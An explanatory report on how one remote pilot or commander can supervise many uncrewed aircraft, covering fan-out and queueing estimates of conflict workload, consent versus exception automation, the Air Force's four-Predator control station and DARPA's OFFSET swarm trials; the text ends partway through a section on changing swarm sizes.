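# One pilot, many uncrewed aircraft: supervision and automatic conflict resolution

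## Why one pilot cannot resolve every conflict by hand

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board. Small ones, commonly called drones, deliver parcels and take aerial photographs. Larger ones fly military surveillance missions, and several companies are developing uncrewed cargo aircraft and air taxis. A remote pilot on the ground is responsible for the flight and sends commands by radio. Large uncrewed aircraft usually fly with at least one remote pilot each, but operators want to use fewer pilots than aircraft. In a 1:N operation, one remote pilot is responsible for N aircraft at once. In an m:N operation, a team of m pilots shares N aircraft, with m smaller than N.

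Lacher (2025), in *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, reported that regulators had already allowed one pilot to fly several aircraft in limited areas, usually with small drones in airspace where other aircraft are rare. The delivery company Wing was flying this way in Dallas. Lacher's memorandum, which collects the ideas of a NASA working group, gives two commercial motives: lower operating costs and the freedom to grow without hiring a pilot for every new aircraft. Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, point to a shortage of pilots as demand for air cargo rises. On the military side, a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that NATO countries cannot count on enough people or training capacity to give every uncrewed platform its own operator.

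### From flying to supervising

A pilot in a cockpit looks out for other traffic, judges whether it is coming closer and turns away if needed. A remote pilot has no window and relies on sensors, software and displays to do this. Engineers call the combination detect and avoid. A remote pilot with a single aircraft can still follow the flight from take-off to landing. When an alert sounds, the pilot usually knows where the aircraft is and what the traffic around it has been doing.

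A pilot who supervises several aircraft cannot watch any one of them continuously. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes the control of an aircraft as three nested loops, a model from earlier work by the engineer Mary Cummings and others. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable, the next takes it along its route, and the outermost covers the purpose of the mission and the use of cameras or other payload. Working in the innermost loop takes so much attention that little remains for a second aircraft, so the pilot has to leave stability and routine navigation to automation and step in only when something needs a decision. At each of these frequent interruptions, the pilot must notice which aircraft needs help, work out what is going on around it, choose a solution, send the command and go back to the rest.

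*A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, by Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, describes one pilot supervising four cargo aircraft in Texas. The first has just left Fort Worth, the second is approaching the Dallas area, the third is taxiing at Waco, and the fourth is joining the traffic around a small airport with no control tower. Knowing the traffic near Fort Worth doesn't help the pilot at the small airport. Human factors researchers call the missing knowledge situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. A pilot of one aircraft builds it up during the flight, but a pilot of four may have to build it from scratch while a conflict is developing.

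### Three layers of separation

Two aircraft are in conflict when they are predicted to come closer than the required distance if neither changes course. Most conflicts do not become collisions, because aviation has several safeguards to prevent this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, distinguishes three layers of safeguards, which Lacher describes for uncrewed aircraft.

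In strategic deconfliction, the first layer, planners and their software remove conflicts between flight plans before take-off or well ahead of time, for instance by giving two flights different arrival slots at the same landing site. They have hours to do this before departure. In flight, software can still find conflicts tens of minutes ahead if operators share their intended routes. Strategic deconfliction does little to prevent conflicts with light aircraft flying by sight, because most of their pilots file no flight plan to compare.

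The next task is staying well clear, which means keeping a margin of distance and time from other aircraft. Where air traffic controllers provide separation, they do much of this work by voice. Elsewhere, pilots do it themselves. A pilot looking out of a window can judge what counts as "well clear", but an uncrewed aircraft needs a numerical definition. The US standard that Lacher cites for flight between airports sets a horizontal margin of 4,000 feet and a time margin of 35 seconds for traffic that carries a transponder or broadcasts its position. For traffic that sends no signal, the horizontal margin is 2,200 feet and there is no time margin. The vertical margin is 450 feet in both cases. *Detect and Avoid*, part of the manual for the open-source autopilot PX4, follows a standard for small drones and gives smaller margins of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically.

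The pilot has little time to maintain this margin. In the alerting scheme for larger uncrewed aircraft, a corrective alert appears about 75 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear, and a more urgent warning appears at about 25 seconds. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 300 knots cover just over six nautical miles in 75 seconds.

If the margin fails, collision avoidance remains. Airliners carry TCAS II, which gives the crew a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. According to the FAA, the advisory comes about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. The Flight Safety Foundation, relaying FAA guidance, warns that a late response by the crew can cancel the protection. A remote pilot has the same few seconds, minus the radio link's delay in each direction, and may be looking at another aircraft when the advisory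 arrives.

Sakakeeny and colleagues split the job of keeping aircraft apart into four steps: gathering information, judging whether there is a problem, planning a solution, and carrying it out. They ask who should lead as the time to a conflict runs down. Their answer depends on how many aircraft the pilot is supervising and whether the radio link works.

| Time left | One pilot per aircraft | Few pilots, many aircraft | Lost link |
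| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ample | Air traffic controller | Remote pilot, with help from software | Software on the aircraft |
| Shorter | Remote pilot, with detect and avoid | Software at the ground station, with the pilot overseeing it | Software on the aircraft |
| Last moments | Software on the aircraft | Software on the aircraft | Software on the aircraft |

A pilot with many aircraft answers instructions too slowly for the controller to rely on, so the pilot takes over the controller's early role in resolving conflicts. The pilot also lacks time for the middle role, which passes to software. The last role stays with the aircraft, however many the pilot has. If the link fails, nobody on the ground can command the aircraft, so it needs the means to keep itself apart from other traffic. The scheme is a proposal and leaves some large questions open, including whether the pilot should remain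 responsible for a manoeuvre that software chose and flew.

### An estimate of capacity, and a correction

Roboticists met the problem of one person and many machines before aviation did, and the usual starting point is a formula from ground robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as the time for which a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is the time a person then needs to put it right. (They prefer the term interaction effort, because much of the work is thinking and an observer cannot time it exactly.) The number of robots that one person can run at once is the fan-out:

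N = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A robot's cycle consists of neglect time, when it runs unattended, and interaction time, when it needs the person. The person can serve other robots during the neglect time, so the formula gives the number of interactions that fit into one cycle. If an aircraft flies for four and a half minutes before it needs the pilot and each intervention takes 30 seconds, then N = 270/30 + 1 = 10. The pilot attends to the ten aircraft in turn and finishes with the tenth just as the first needs help again.

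Real aircraft don't need attention at such regular intervals, and Olsen and Goodrich give several reasons to treat the result as an upper limit. Neglect time shrinks when there are more obstacles (for an aircraft, more traffic). A designer can also lengthen it in useless ways, such as making the robot slower. Interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the person has to remember the state of each one. Both quantities on the right of the formula therefore depend on the N it is used to calculate.

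The formula also assumes that the person turns to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption. An aircraft may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. They add both delays to the denominator:

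N = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example, an average wait of 30 seconds, as long as the intervention itself, reduces capacity from 10 aircraft to 270/60 + 1 = 5.5.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits by putting 12 people, most of them with some piloting experience, in charge of four simulated armed drones. The drones flew themselves along planned routes to attack air defences. The operators had to replan when targets or threats changed, which happened seven times in an easier half-hour session and 13 times in a harder one. Waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits because the operator had not realised that a drone needed attention averaged 264 seconds. The second kind made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the measured waits in the formula lowered the estimated capacity in the harder session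 by 36% to 67%, depending on what help the software gave.

Operators had the most trouble with a version of the software that looked ahead for periods when several drones would need them at once and suggested changes to the schedule. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and stopped noticing the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, and the task was very different from avoiding traffic. But the gap between 264 seconds and 35 is hard to explain by chance alone. It means that a calculation based on queues, like the one below, leaves out the kind of delay that made up most of the total in this experiment.

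*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long a person believes it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots one person could manage. In the paper's own model, the more the person misjudges the robot, the further the number achieved falls below the maximum.

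### A queue of conflicts

Fan-out deals in averages, but conflicts arrive at irregular times, sometimes two together. A simple queue shows what follows from that. The figures in it are illustrative and come from no measurement. (NASA has timed pilots who had one, three and five aircraft.)

Suppose that each aircraft meets two conflicts an hour, at random and independently of the others, and that each conflict takes the pilot 30 seconds to resolve by hand. The pilot has no other duties. With N aircraft there are 2N conflicts an hour, and the chance that at least one new conflict arises while the pilot is dealing with the present one is

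1 − exp(−N × 2 × 30/3600)

That is about 8% for 5 aircraft, 28% for 20 and 57% for 50. With 60 aircraft, resolving conflicts takes 60 × 2 × 30 = 3,600 seconds an hour, which is all of the pilot's time. The fan-out formula also gives 60 aircraft. If each aircraft has a conflict every 1,800 seconds and the pilot spends 30 seconds resolving it, the neglect time is 1,770 seconds, and 1,770/30 + 1 = 60.

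However, waiting times become intolerable well below the limit of 60. Suppose conflicts arrive at random and each takes a fixed 30 seconds to handle. If the pilot is busy for a share s of the time, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the pilot can begin as 30 × s / (2 × (1 − s)) seconds.

| Aircraft | Share of the pilot's time | Chance of a new conflict during the 30 seconds | Average wait |
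| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8% | 8% | 1.4 seconds |
| 20 | 33% | 28% | 7.5 seconds |
| 50 | 83% | 57% | 75 seconds |
| 60 | 100% | 63% | grows without limit |

On these assumptions, a pilot could resolve conflicts by hand with 5 aircraft. A second conflict seldom arises while the pilot is resolving the first, and when one does, it waits less than 30 seconds, within the 75 seconds that the corrective alert allows. With 20 aircraft, the average wait is still comfortably short, but a new conflict arises during more than a quarter of conflicts. With 50, the pilot is still idle for a sixth of the hour, but the average wait is the full 75 seconds and some conflicts wait far longer. In more than a third of conflicts, the aircraft would lose its well clear margin before the pilot turned to it.

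People also cannot work at full load. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Here, a pilot reaches that threshold with 42 aircraft, and the average wait is 35 seconds. Taking the most urgent conflict first would help a little, but real conflicts make the problem harder because they do not arrive independently. A thunderstorm that pushes one aircraft off its route also pushes its neighbours off theirs, so the conflicts arrive together.

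The conflicts considered so far were with aircraft outside the fleet, whose number does not depend on the fleet's size. If the fleet shares a small area, its own aircraft can also conflict with each other, and these conflicts can grow with the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2. Five aircraft form 10 pairs, 20 form 190, and 50 form 1,225. If each pair comes into conflict once every ten hours, five aircraft add one conflict an hour, which is manageable, but 50 add more than 122. A pilot who spends 30 seconds on each conflict can handle only 120 an hour, so the 50 aircraft would exceed the pilot's capacity even with no outside traffic.

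Conflicts grow with the number of aircraft pairs in the worst case, when aircraft criss-cross the same airspace without coordination. An operator can avoid most of that growth through strategic deconfliction, by spreading the aircraft out or planning routes that do not meet. Drone fleets depend on this even more because ASTM (2023), the standards body whose margins the PX4 autopilot uses, wrote its detect-and-avoid standard to keep small drones away from crewed aircraft and left encounters between drones for later.

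### Asking the pilot, or telling the pilot

If the pilot has no time to work out each manoeuvre, software can do it, and the designer has to decide what the pilot still does. Under management by consent, the aircraft flies the software's proposed manoeuvre only after the pilot approves it. Under management by exception, the aircraft flies it unless the pilot objects. Sakakeeny and colleagues place these in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from the human doing everything to the machine doing everything, with no human ever necessary.

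Consent shortens the queue. If approving a ready-made manoeuvre takes 10 seconds where devising one took 30, the pilot in the example reaches full load at 180 aircraft instead of 60. But each conflict still needs the pilot's approval, and if the pilot is busy, the two aircraft keep converging. Under exception, the manoeuvre goes ahead unless the pilot stops it, so a busy pilot no longer delays it, even when it is a bad one.

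The pilot also needs enough time to object. In the simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, one version of the software armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. That is longer than the 25 seconds between the urgent traffic warning and the loss of well clear. A veto period that fits into the time available may be too short for a pilot who was attending to a different aircraft when it began. In the last seconds before a collision, the pilot has little practical chance to object.

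Experiments have not settled whether consent or exception is better. Porat and colleagues report a study by Ruff and others in which one person controlled several simulated vehicles while looking for targets. Consent gave better results than both manual control and exception. In Cummings and Mitchell's data, the version with exception lost the least capacity to waiting, but it still lost 36%, because operators who had less to do still failed to notice problems outside the automated tasks. Both experiments dealt with targets, where a person may have reason to disagree with the machine and some time to do so. When two aircraft are 20 seconds apart, the delay from an extra human decision is much more serious. The case for exception, or for no human decision at all, is strongest there, while the case for consent is strongest for route changes many minutes ahead.

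### Watching automation that rarely fails

If software handles the manoeuvres, the pilot must still check that the software works and take over if it does not. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that people are badly suited to both tasks. The paper deals mainly with chemical plants and power stations, where operators sat in control rooms while automatic controllers ran the process. Bainbridge argues that designers automate because they regard the human as slow and unreliable, then leave that same human the tasks they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest.

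Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth, published in 1950, which suggested that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement. An alarm can replace constant watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails, and people do not check equipment well after it has worked reliably for a long time. This is usually called complacency, though it is a normal human response. If the software chose a wrong manoeuvre once in 10,000 conflicts, the pilot with 20 aircraft and 40 conflicts an hour would see about one mistake in 250 hours of watching, and would have to recognise it within seconds.

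If software can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster and more precisely, a person cannot check its decisions as they are made. Bainbridge concludes that the operator can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable in general terms. This is a problem for collision avoidance, because software may calculate that an aircraft should climb when a human would have descended, and a pilot who overrules it could be correcting an error or introducing one.

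Taking over is harder still. Manual skill fades without practice, so a former expert who has spent months watching automation may handle the controls like a beginner. Understanding the current situation takes time. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a pilot who learns of a software failure from a 25-second warning has no such preparation time. Takeovers also happen, nearly by definition, when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than ordinary operation.

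Bainbridge's paper is a short argument with few data of its own, and some of its points apply better than others to a pilot supervising many aircraft. The half-hour limit on attention applies when little is happening, so it matters more for a quiet fleet over open country than for a busy fleet over a city, where the pilot may receive 40 alerts an hour. Bainbridge acknowledges this, noting that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in thinking about the process. The problems of complacency and of checking the computer remain on a busy shift, and if anything get worse, because the pilot has less time to look at each decision.

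Good displays can help an operator notice problems on more aircraft than the operator can manage. Porat and colleagues asked five experienced military drone operators to monitor the engine, communications and other health readings of five simulated aircraft. With a paper checklist and one aircraft on the screen at a time, checking a single aircraft took five minutes and tracing the source of a fault took 13. The researchers then showed all the aircraft at once and flagged each reading as normal, doubtful or faulty. A check now took two minutes, the operators detected most faults within about five seconds, and the times were the same with ten aircraft. After further changes, one operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft, but the limit was three when operators also had to manage the missions and cameras.

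Bainbridge proposes that operators practise by hand for a short time in every shift, or on a simulator. A person can work out what is happening when a failure leaves several minutes, but a failure that leaves only a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge argues, the system should not exist. By that rule, the remote pilot cannot be the backup for the last layer of separation, whether supervising one aircraft or fifty. The pilot is a plausible backup for slower failures, such as a degrading sensor, a storm across the planned routes, or an aircraft that has to land early. Practice and spare attention make the most difference in these cases, and the more reliable the automation, the more of that practice has to come from deliberate training.

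### An objection to counting aircraft

All of this work tries to determine the number of aircraft per pilot, but Hancock, Mouloua and colleagues (2007), in *Provocation*, asked whether that is the right question. They preferred one aircraft per operator and expected the pressure for higher ratios to lead to conflicting sensory input, overloaded decision-making and confused responses. They pointed out that a single uncrewed aircraft at the time needed a whole team to launch, control, recover and maintain it, while planners were already talking about four aircraft per operator and some about hundreds. They granted that people might well manage several aircraft, since people adapt to almost anything, but they did not consider that a reason for designers to require it.

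John Senders, an engineer and psychologist, replied that they were too pessimistic about the operator, according to Porat and colleagues. He said that with suitable displays one person had long ago controlled two difficult systems at once, and that even a modestly intelligent design would let someone monitor several aircraft efficiently. He also took the doubt about the ratio further, arguing that the number of aircraft per operator becomes irrelevant if a team flexibly passes tasks to whoever is free.

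Tal Oron-Gilad, who signed the 2007 critique, also worked on the tests with 15 and three aircraft. That work reached a conclusion close to Senders's position. Porat and colleagues compared single operators with teams that had the same number of vehicles. Teams generally did better, except when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, where a single operator had the advantage of not having to explain anything to a colleague.

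The objection is right that a ratio such as 1:20 is not enough to judge whether a pilot can cope. In the queue above, whether 20 aircraft are manageable also depends on how often they meet traffic, how long each conflict takes and whether software or the pilot resolves it. A team is a queue with more people serving it, so it too can have more conflicts than people. Teams help because different pilots' workloads seldom peak at the same time, provided that a pilot in difficulty can hand aircraft over quickly enough. Wolter and Davikoff discussed such handoffs with pilots, air traffic controllers and a dispatcher. The pilots mostly wanted to keep the aircraft that was in trouble and hand over the ones flying normally, because they would not have time to explain a developing problem to a colleague. The participants had little enthusiasm for keeping spare pilots on standby, since that would use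 up the staff the arrangement was supposed to save.

The US Air Force's Multi-Aircraft Control arrangement let one pilot handle several drones. According to one account in Defense One (2015), it saved no staff, because pilots still had to be available in case a quiet mission suddenly needed its own pilot.

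## Two military trials: four Predators and a swarm of a hundred robots

The Air Force first flew Multi-Aircraft Control in September 2005 with the MQ-1 Predator, a propeller-driven surveillance aircraft that can stay in the air for about a day. In November 2021 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had one person run a swarm of about a hundred small drones and ground robots in a mock town. The Predator pilot remained the pilot of every aircraft, while the swarm commander flew none of the vehicles and left them to find their own routes.

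### One pilot, four Predators

A Predator normally had a crew of three on the ground. The pilot flew the aircraft and commanded the mission, a sensor operator worked the cameras, and a mission intelligence coordinator dealt with the intelligence staff. Multi-Aircraft Control changed only the pilot's job. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*, one pilot at a new ground station controlled two aircraft over southern Nevada on 12 and 13 September 2005, and four on the next two days. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator. The pilot could work actively with one Predator while the other three flew nearby on standby.

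The arrangement assumes that only one aircraft at a time needs the pilot. In the fan-out formula's terms, the three circling aircraft have long neglect times, so the pilot can give the fourth nearly all of their attention. The test unit had spent six months on training and safety plans, and its pilots were impressed. But four days of carefully planned flights are weak evidence about what happens when two aircraft need the pilot at once.

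Dumboski (2006), in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, reported that the station became operational in March 2006 and that a squadron was training on it while flying missions over Iraq. The pilots had started with one and two aircraft, moved up to three, and were due to reach four by January 2007. The squadron's director of operations valued the extra sorties per pilot. The extra sorties per ground station also mattered, because the squadron could have only a limited number of stations.

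### A model of the pilot's workload

Five years later, two master's students at the Air Force Institute of Technology tested the idea in a computer model. *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011) lists everything a Predator pilot does in a shift and simulates the shift with one to four aircraft. The model uses multiple resource theory, which holds that people have several separate mental channels for taking in information and acting on it. Each task has a demand score from 0 to 7 on each channel it uses. When tasks overlap, the model combines their scores and adds a penalty if they compete for the same channel. Reading two screens at once therefore gets a higher workload score than reading one screen while listening to the radio.

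The resulting number has no natural unit, so McGrogan and Schneider talked to serving Predator pilots and set a saturation threshold of 60, above which a pilot's performance may suffer if the load lasts. In a separate simulation, they estimated how many fewer pilots the Air Force would need.

| Aircraft per pilot | Pilots saved | Workload on quiet missions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 45% | Below 25 for 91% of the time, no saturation |
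| 3 | 60% | Overlapping tasks build up rapidly |
| 4 | 67% | Above 60 for 21% of the time |

In a three-hour shift, 21% is about 38 minutes. That figure is for quiet missions, with every aircraft on routine surveillance. When the researchers added dynamic events, such as a surveillance task that changes quickly, the estimates regularly passed 100, partly because these events require a lot of talking. Yet the designers had intended the station for this mix of one busy aircraft and three quiet ones.

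Most of the saving comes from the second aircraft, which the simulated pilot could manage easily. The fourth adds only seven percentage points and saturates the pilot. These estimates are optimistic because the staffing simulation set no limit on workload.

The workload figures come from a model that is unrealistic in two ways. A real pilot would postpone some tasks to smooth out peaks in workload, but the simulated pilot never does, so the model overstates the peaks. (Postponing a task makes some aircraft wait, which Cummings and Mitchell found so damaging.) The model also assumes that the sensor operators, radio links and aircraft all work perfectly except in the emergency runs, which understates the workload.

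### Why the Predator station did not become the norm

In 2009 the station was still an exception. The Air Force flew each Predator with its own crew and ground station, according to SatNews (2009), and its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, wanted pilots to fly more than one. At one stage the service had a single console for four Predators, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In July 2009, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* still described multi-aircraft control as a goal. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) listed the usual crew of a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence coordinator.

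The Air Force did not use the station more widely, even though it still needed pilots. In 2020 *Military Personnel*, a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found the Air Force short of both drone pilots and sensor operators.

The answer is partly inference. One reason is the need for standby pilots, which Defense One described. McGrogan and Schneider describe a prototype station with a desk for a second pilot for this purpose. If the second pilot sits there throughout the shift, four aircraft need two pilots, but if that pilot is doing other work, the handover takes time.

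Pilots were also a small part of the staff. Four separate Predator crews have 12 people. Using one pilot for all four cuts the total to nine, a saving of a quarter before counting standby pilots, because each aircraft still needs its own sensor operator and coordinator. The U.S. *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of May 2009 put the whole drone workforce at nearly 15,000, of whom about 1,650 were pilots. Some 5,500 people maintained the aircraft, and a similar number processed the data they collected. The Air Force nevertheless hoped that multi-aircraft control and autonomy would overcome many of the staffing problems.

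Timing probably also played a part. According to Air Force Reserve Command's history, the Air Force introduced the Predator's successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, in 2006, the year the station entered service. Under the 2009 plan, Reapers would take over all the combat patrols by 2016. In 2011, according to McGrogan and Schneider, the Air Force had still not formally defined how multi-aircraft control should work.

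The station also did not solve the problem of avoiding other traffic. In 2014, Air Force drones in the United States still had to stay in special use airspace unless the FAA accepted a safety measure, such as a crewed chase aircraft to look out for them. The Air Force was still developing sensors that would let drones watch for traffic themselves. A pilot controlling four Predators therefore depended on other people to keep other aircraft away.

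### A commander who calls plays

DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) aimed to use up to 250 air and ground vehicles in a built-up area, too many to control one by one. Two industrial teams each built a complete system. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes Northrop Grumman's, with which a single user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 of them in the air, at the final exercise in November 2021. The workload measurements come from the other system, CCAST, built by a team led by Raytheon BBN with Oregon State University and a third partner.

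The CCAST commander wears a virtual reality headset, sees the town in three dimensions and chooses from a list of "plays". In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams, who led the university's part, compares the commander to a quarterback, who picks a prepared play and adjusts it to the weather and the opposing team, and the players carry it out. In the play the team used most for gathering information, five drones inspect a building. Four look at the sides with forward-facing cameras and the fifth looks down at the roof. The commander names the building, software picks the nearest suitable drones, and each drone works out its own route.

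Taranta and colleagues explain the advantage in terms of command complexity, which measures how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If the robots work independently and the operator instructs each one, the effort grows in proportion to their number. If the operator has to coordinate them closely, it can grow faster. With plays, the effort depends mainly on the number of tasks. Inspecting 12 buildings takes 60 drones but only 12 plays, and if the team has prepared the whole mission in advance, the commander can launch all 60 with one command.

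The software also has to handle routine interruptions. A small drone's battery lasted 10 to 20 minutes, while a deployment could last three and a half hours. Replacing each of 60 drones every 15 minutes would mean four replacements a minute, more than a person could arrange while doing anything else. In CCAST, a drone with a low battery signalled for a replacement, and the software sent one.

### Three to five minutes of overload

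*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports measurements of the commander's workload at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell on the Kentucky–Tennessee border. Every ten minutes, the researchers asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue. The commander also wore body sensors, and an algorithm used their signals to estimate five components of workload and an overall level. The measurements covered about ten days.

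The workload estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions. Adams says in the interview that each overload lasted three to five minutes and typically occurred under heavy stress, such as on a day when gusts reached 29 miles an hour and the drones struggled. When asked afterwards, the commander denied ever feeling unable to continue. Workload rose while the commander adjusted a play and fell sharply once the play was under way. Launching a prepared mission plan caused no visible rise.

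These results are encouraging, but they come from very few people. Adams and colleagues write of "the swarm commander" in the singular, while Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* refers to several trained commanders. Either way, the commanders knew the system far better than a newly hired operator would. A mission could also be completed without every vehicle finishing its task. Simulated attacks put many drones out of action during the exercise, and a staff member later "revived" them so they could fly again.

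An overload of three to five minutes is also long by the standards of air traffic, where a corrective alert comes 75 seconds before the loss of well clear. An overloaded commander could miss that whole interval. The swarm could tolerate such overloads because the commander did not have to keep the drones apart.

### Keeping apart by waiting

The team wanted many drones, so it used cheap ones, at $750 to $3,900 each. At that price they could not carry sensors and computers good enough to detect and avoid each other quickly and accurately. Outdoors they relied on GPS instead. Each drone sent its position over a mobile phone network to a central computer, which passed it on to the others.

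Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, explain how the drones used these positions. After take-off, each drone climbed to a randomly assigned height between 25 and 50 metres, which spread the traffic vertically, while its own computer searched for a clear path. The computer built a tree of possible paths through randomly chosen points, so two drones bound for the same area would usually find different routes.

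If there was no clear path, the drone marked itself as blocked, hovered and kept searching. After ten seconds it restarted the search, and after three restarts it reset the planner completely. It continued this way until a path opened or its battery ran low enough for it to go home. The commander could help by "nudging" a drone to a slightly different height, or by stopping its task and sending it back or somewhere else. The drone could wait safely without an answer from the commander, as long as its information about the other drones was correct.

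The drones' GPS positions could be wrong by up to five metres, more than the two metres the software required between drones. The drones also relied on the phone network to share their positions. Two neighbouring drones could exchange positions only if both were connected to the base station, and buildings often blocked the connection. Taranta and colleagues report that this was a major concern for the CCAST team because it raised the risk of collision. Northrop Grumman's vehicles used a mesh network, in which each vehicle can exchange messages directly with its neighbours and relay messages for others.

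### The crowd at the launch site

The worst crowding occurred where the drones took off and landed. DARPA had deliberately kept the launch area small. Brown and Adams calculated before the exercise that the launch area at Fort Campbell could hold 206 vehicles at the required distances, but the plan called for 240. They then simulated 60 drones inspecting 12 buildings, varying the spacing on the ground from two to five metres and the number of launch waves from one to six, with 90 seconds between waves. They ran 1,600 trials across two possible exercise sites.

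Wider spacing reduced the total time drones spent blocked, with little further gain beyond four metres. Splitting the launch into two or three waves usually reduced it too, but more waves could increase it, and the best number depended on which buildings the drones had to visit. A honeycomb layout fitted more drones into the same space but caused more congestion than a square grid. Blocks became more frequent again after about 14 minutes, when drones with low batteries returned.

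The number of blocks was a misleading measure of how well the swarm performed. At Fort Campbell, the tightest spacing produced the fewest blocks, but some of them were among the longest, and the drones barely moved. A drone that cannot leave the launch area records one long block, while one that gets away may record several short ones along its route.

The researchers compared the simulation with a real shift on 16 November 2021. The team had set out 91 vehicles, 81 of them drones, and used 74 during the shift. The mission began with as many drones as possible at once. In the first hour, 241 blocks lasted a minute or less, 195 of them less than 30 seconds, and very few lasted longer than a minute. The simulation was similar, with an average of 203 blocks of up to 30 seconds. The timing of new blocks in the simulation and in the field had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect.

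In the simulation, most blocks ended within half a minute even though nobody nudged or stopped a drone. This suggests that most of the real blocks would also have cleared without the commander. The comparison is loose, because the simulated attacks removed many drones from the real town and none from the virtual one. Still, it is consistent with the software having handled most of the separation between drones and the commander the rest.

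The blocks also tended to come when the commander issued new tasks, with a moderate correlation of about 0.45 in both the real shift and the simulation. In the previous section's queue, conflicts arise at random, but a commander who launches dozens of drones at once creates a burst of conflicts. An operator can reduce such bursts by releasing the aircraft in stages, which is a simple form of strategic deconfliction.

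### What carries over to civil airspace

Adams argues that the results are relevant to delivery companies, which want one person to be responsible for a hundred drones or more, but calls them a first step towards the evidence that regulators would need. The exercise took place in military airspace, where nearly everything flying was part of the exercise, and the teams shared their vehicles' positions when both flew together. In civil airspace, the swarm may meet a light aircraft that sends no signal and whose pilot doesn't know the swarm is there.

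The mock town measured roughly 350 by 285 metres, so all of it would fit inside the 2,000-foot (610-metre) margin of the small-drone standard. A light aircraft flying low over the town would therefore have conflicted with every airborne drone at once. No commander could have dealt with so many conflicts one by one, and hovering would not have restored the margin. The drones would have had to land or leave in a coordinated way.

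Waiting in place is also possible only for aircraft that can hover. A cargo aeroplane flying at 150 knots covers 1.25 nautical miles in the 30 seconds a drone might spend looking for a path. To wait, it must circle, and the circle must be free of traffic too.

The consequences of an error also differ. A collision between two of the team's most expensive drones over the range would have destroyed less than $8,000 worth of hardware. A margin smaller than the possible GPS error may be an acceptable risk there, but it would not be for an air taxi carrying passengers.

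The ratio of one commander to a hundred vehicles also leaves out the people on the ground. Team members changed the batteries by hand, set out the vehicles and brought them in when it rained. A delivery company could automate some of this work, but until it does, using fewer pilots will reduce only part of its labour bill, as it did for the Air Force.

Assigning tasks to groups, replacing a drone automatically and showing the operator only what matters would transfer more easily to civil use, because these parts of the design do not depend on military airspace. Adams also expects civil operators to have better communications than the exercise did, and tracking devices on their drones. The congestion results apply to any delivery depot where many drones leave and return through the same small area of airspace.

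### Larger teams and changing numbers

Military practice has lagged behind the demonstrations. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2019 DARPA said military drones normally had at least one operator each. Another DARPA programme, CODE, had by then shown one mission commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, including in trials where the communications link was lost and GPS was unavailable.

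Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the software company MSBAI, have since coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. They divide the work by how quickly it has to happen. The person sets goals and limits, authorises actions and handles exceptions, while the aircraft deal locally with anything urgent. This continues the approach of OFFSET at a larger scale. But the simulation mainly tests the software and does not show whether a person could recognise the one exception that matters among so many.

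The number of aircraft may also change during a shift, as some land, fail or pass to a colleague. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested the effect of such changes on 34 volunteers recruited online. The volunteers watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate their own mental workload from 1 to 7. The researchers compared clips with the same number of drones according to whether the previous clip had shown fewer, the same number or more.

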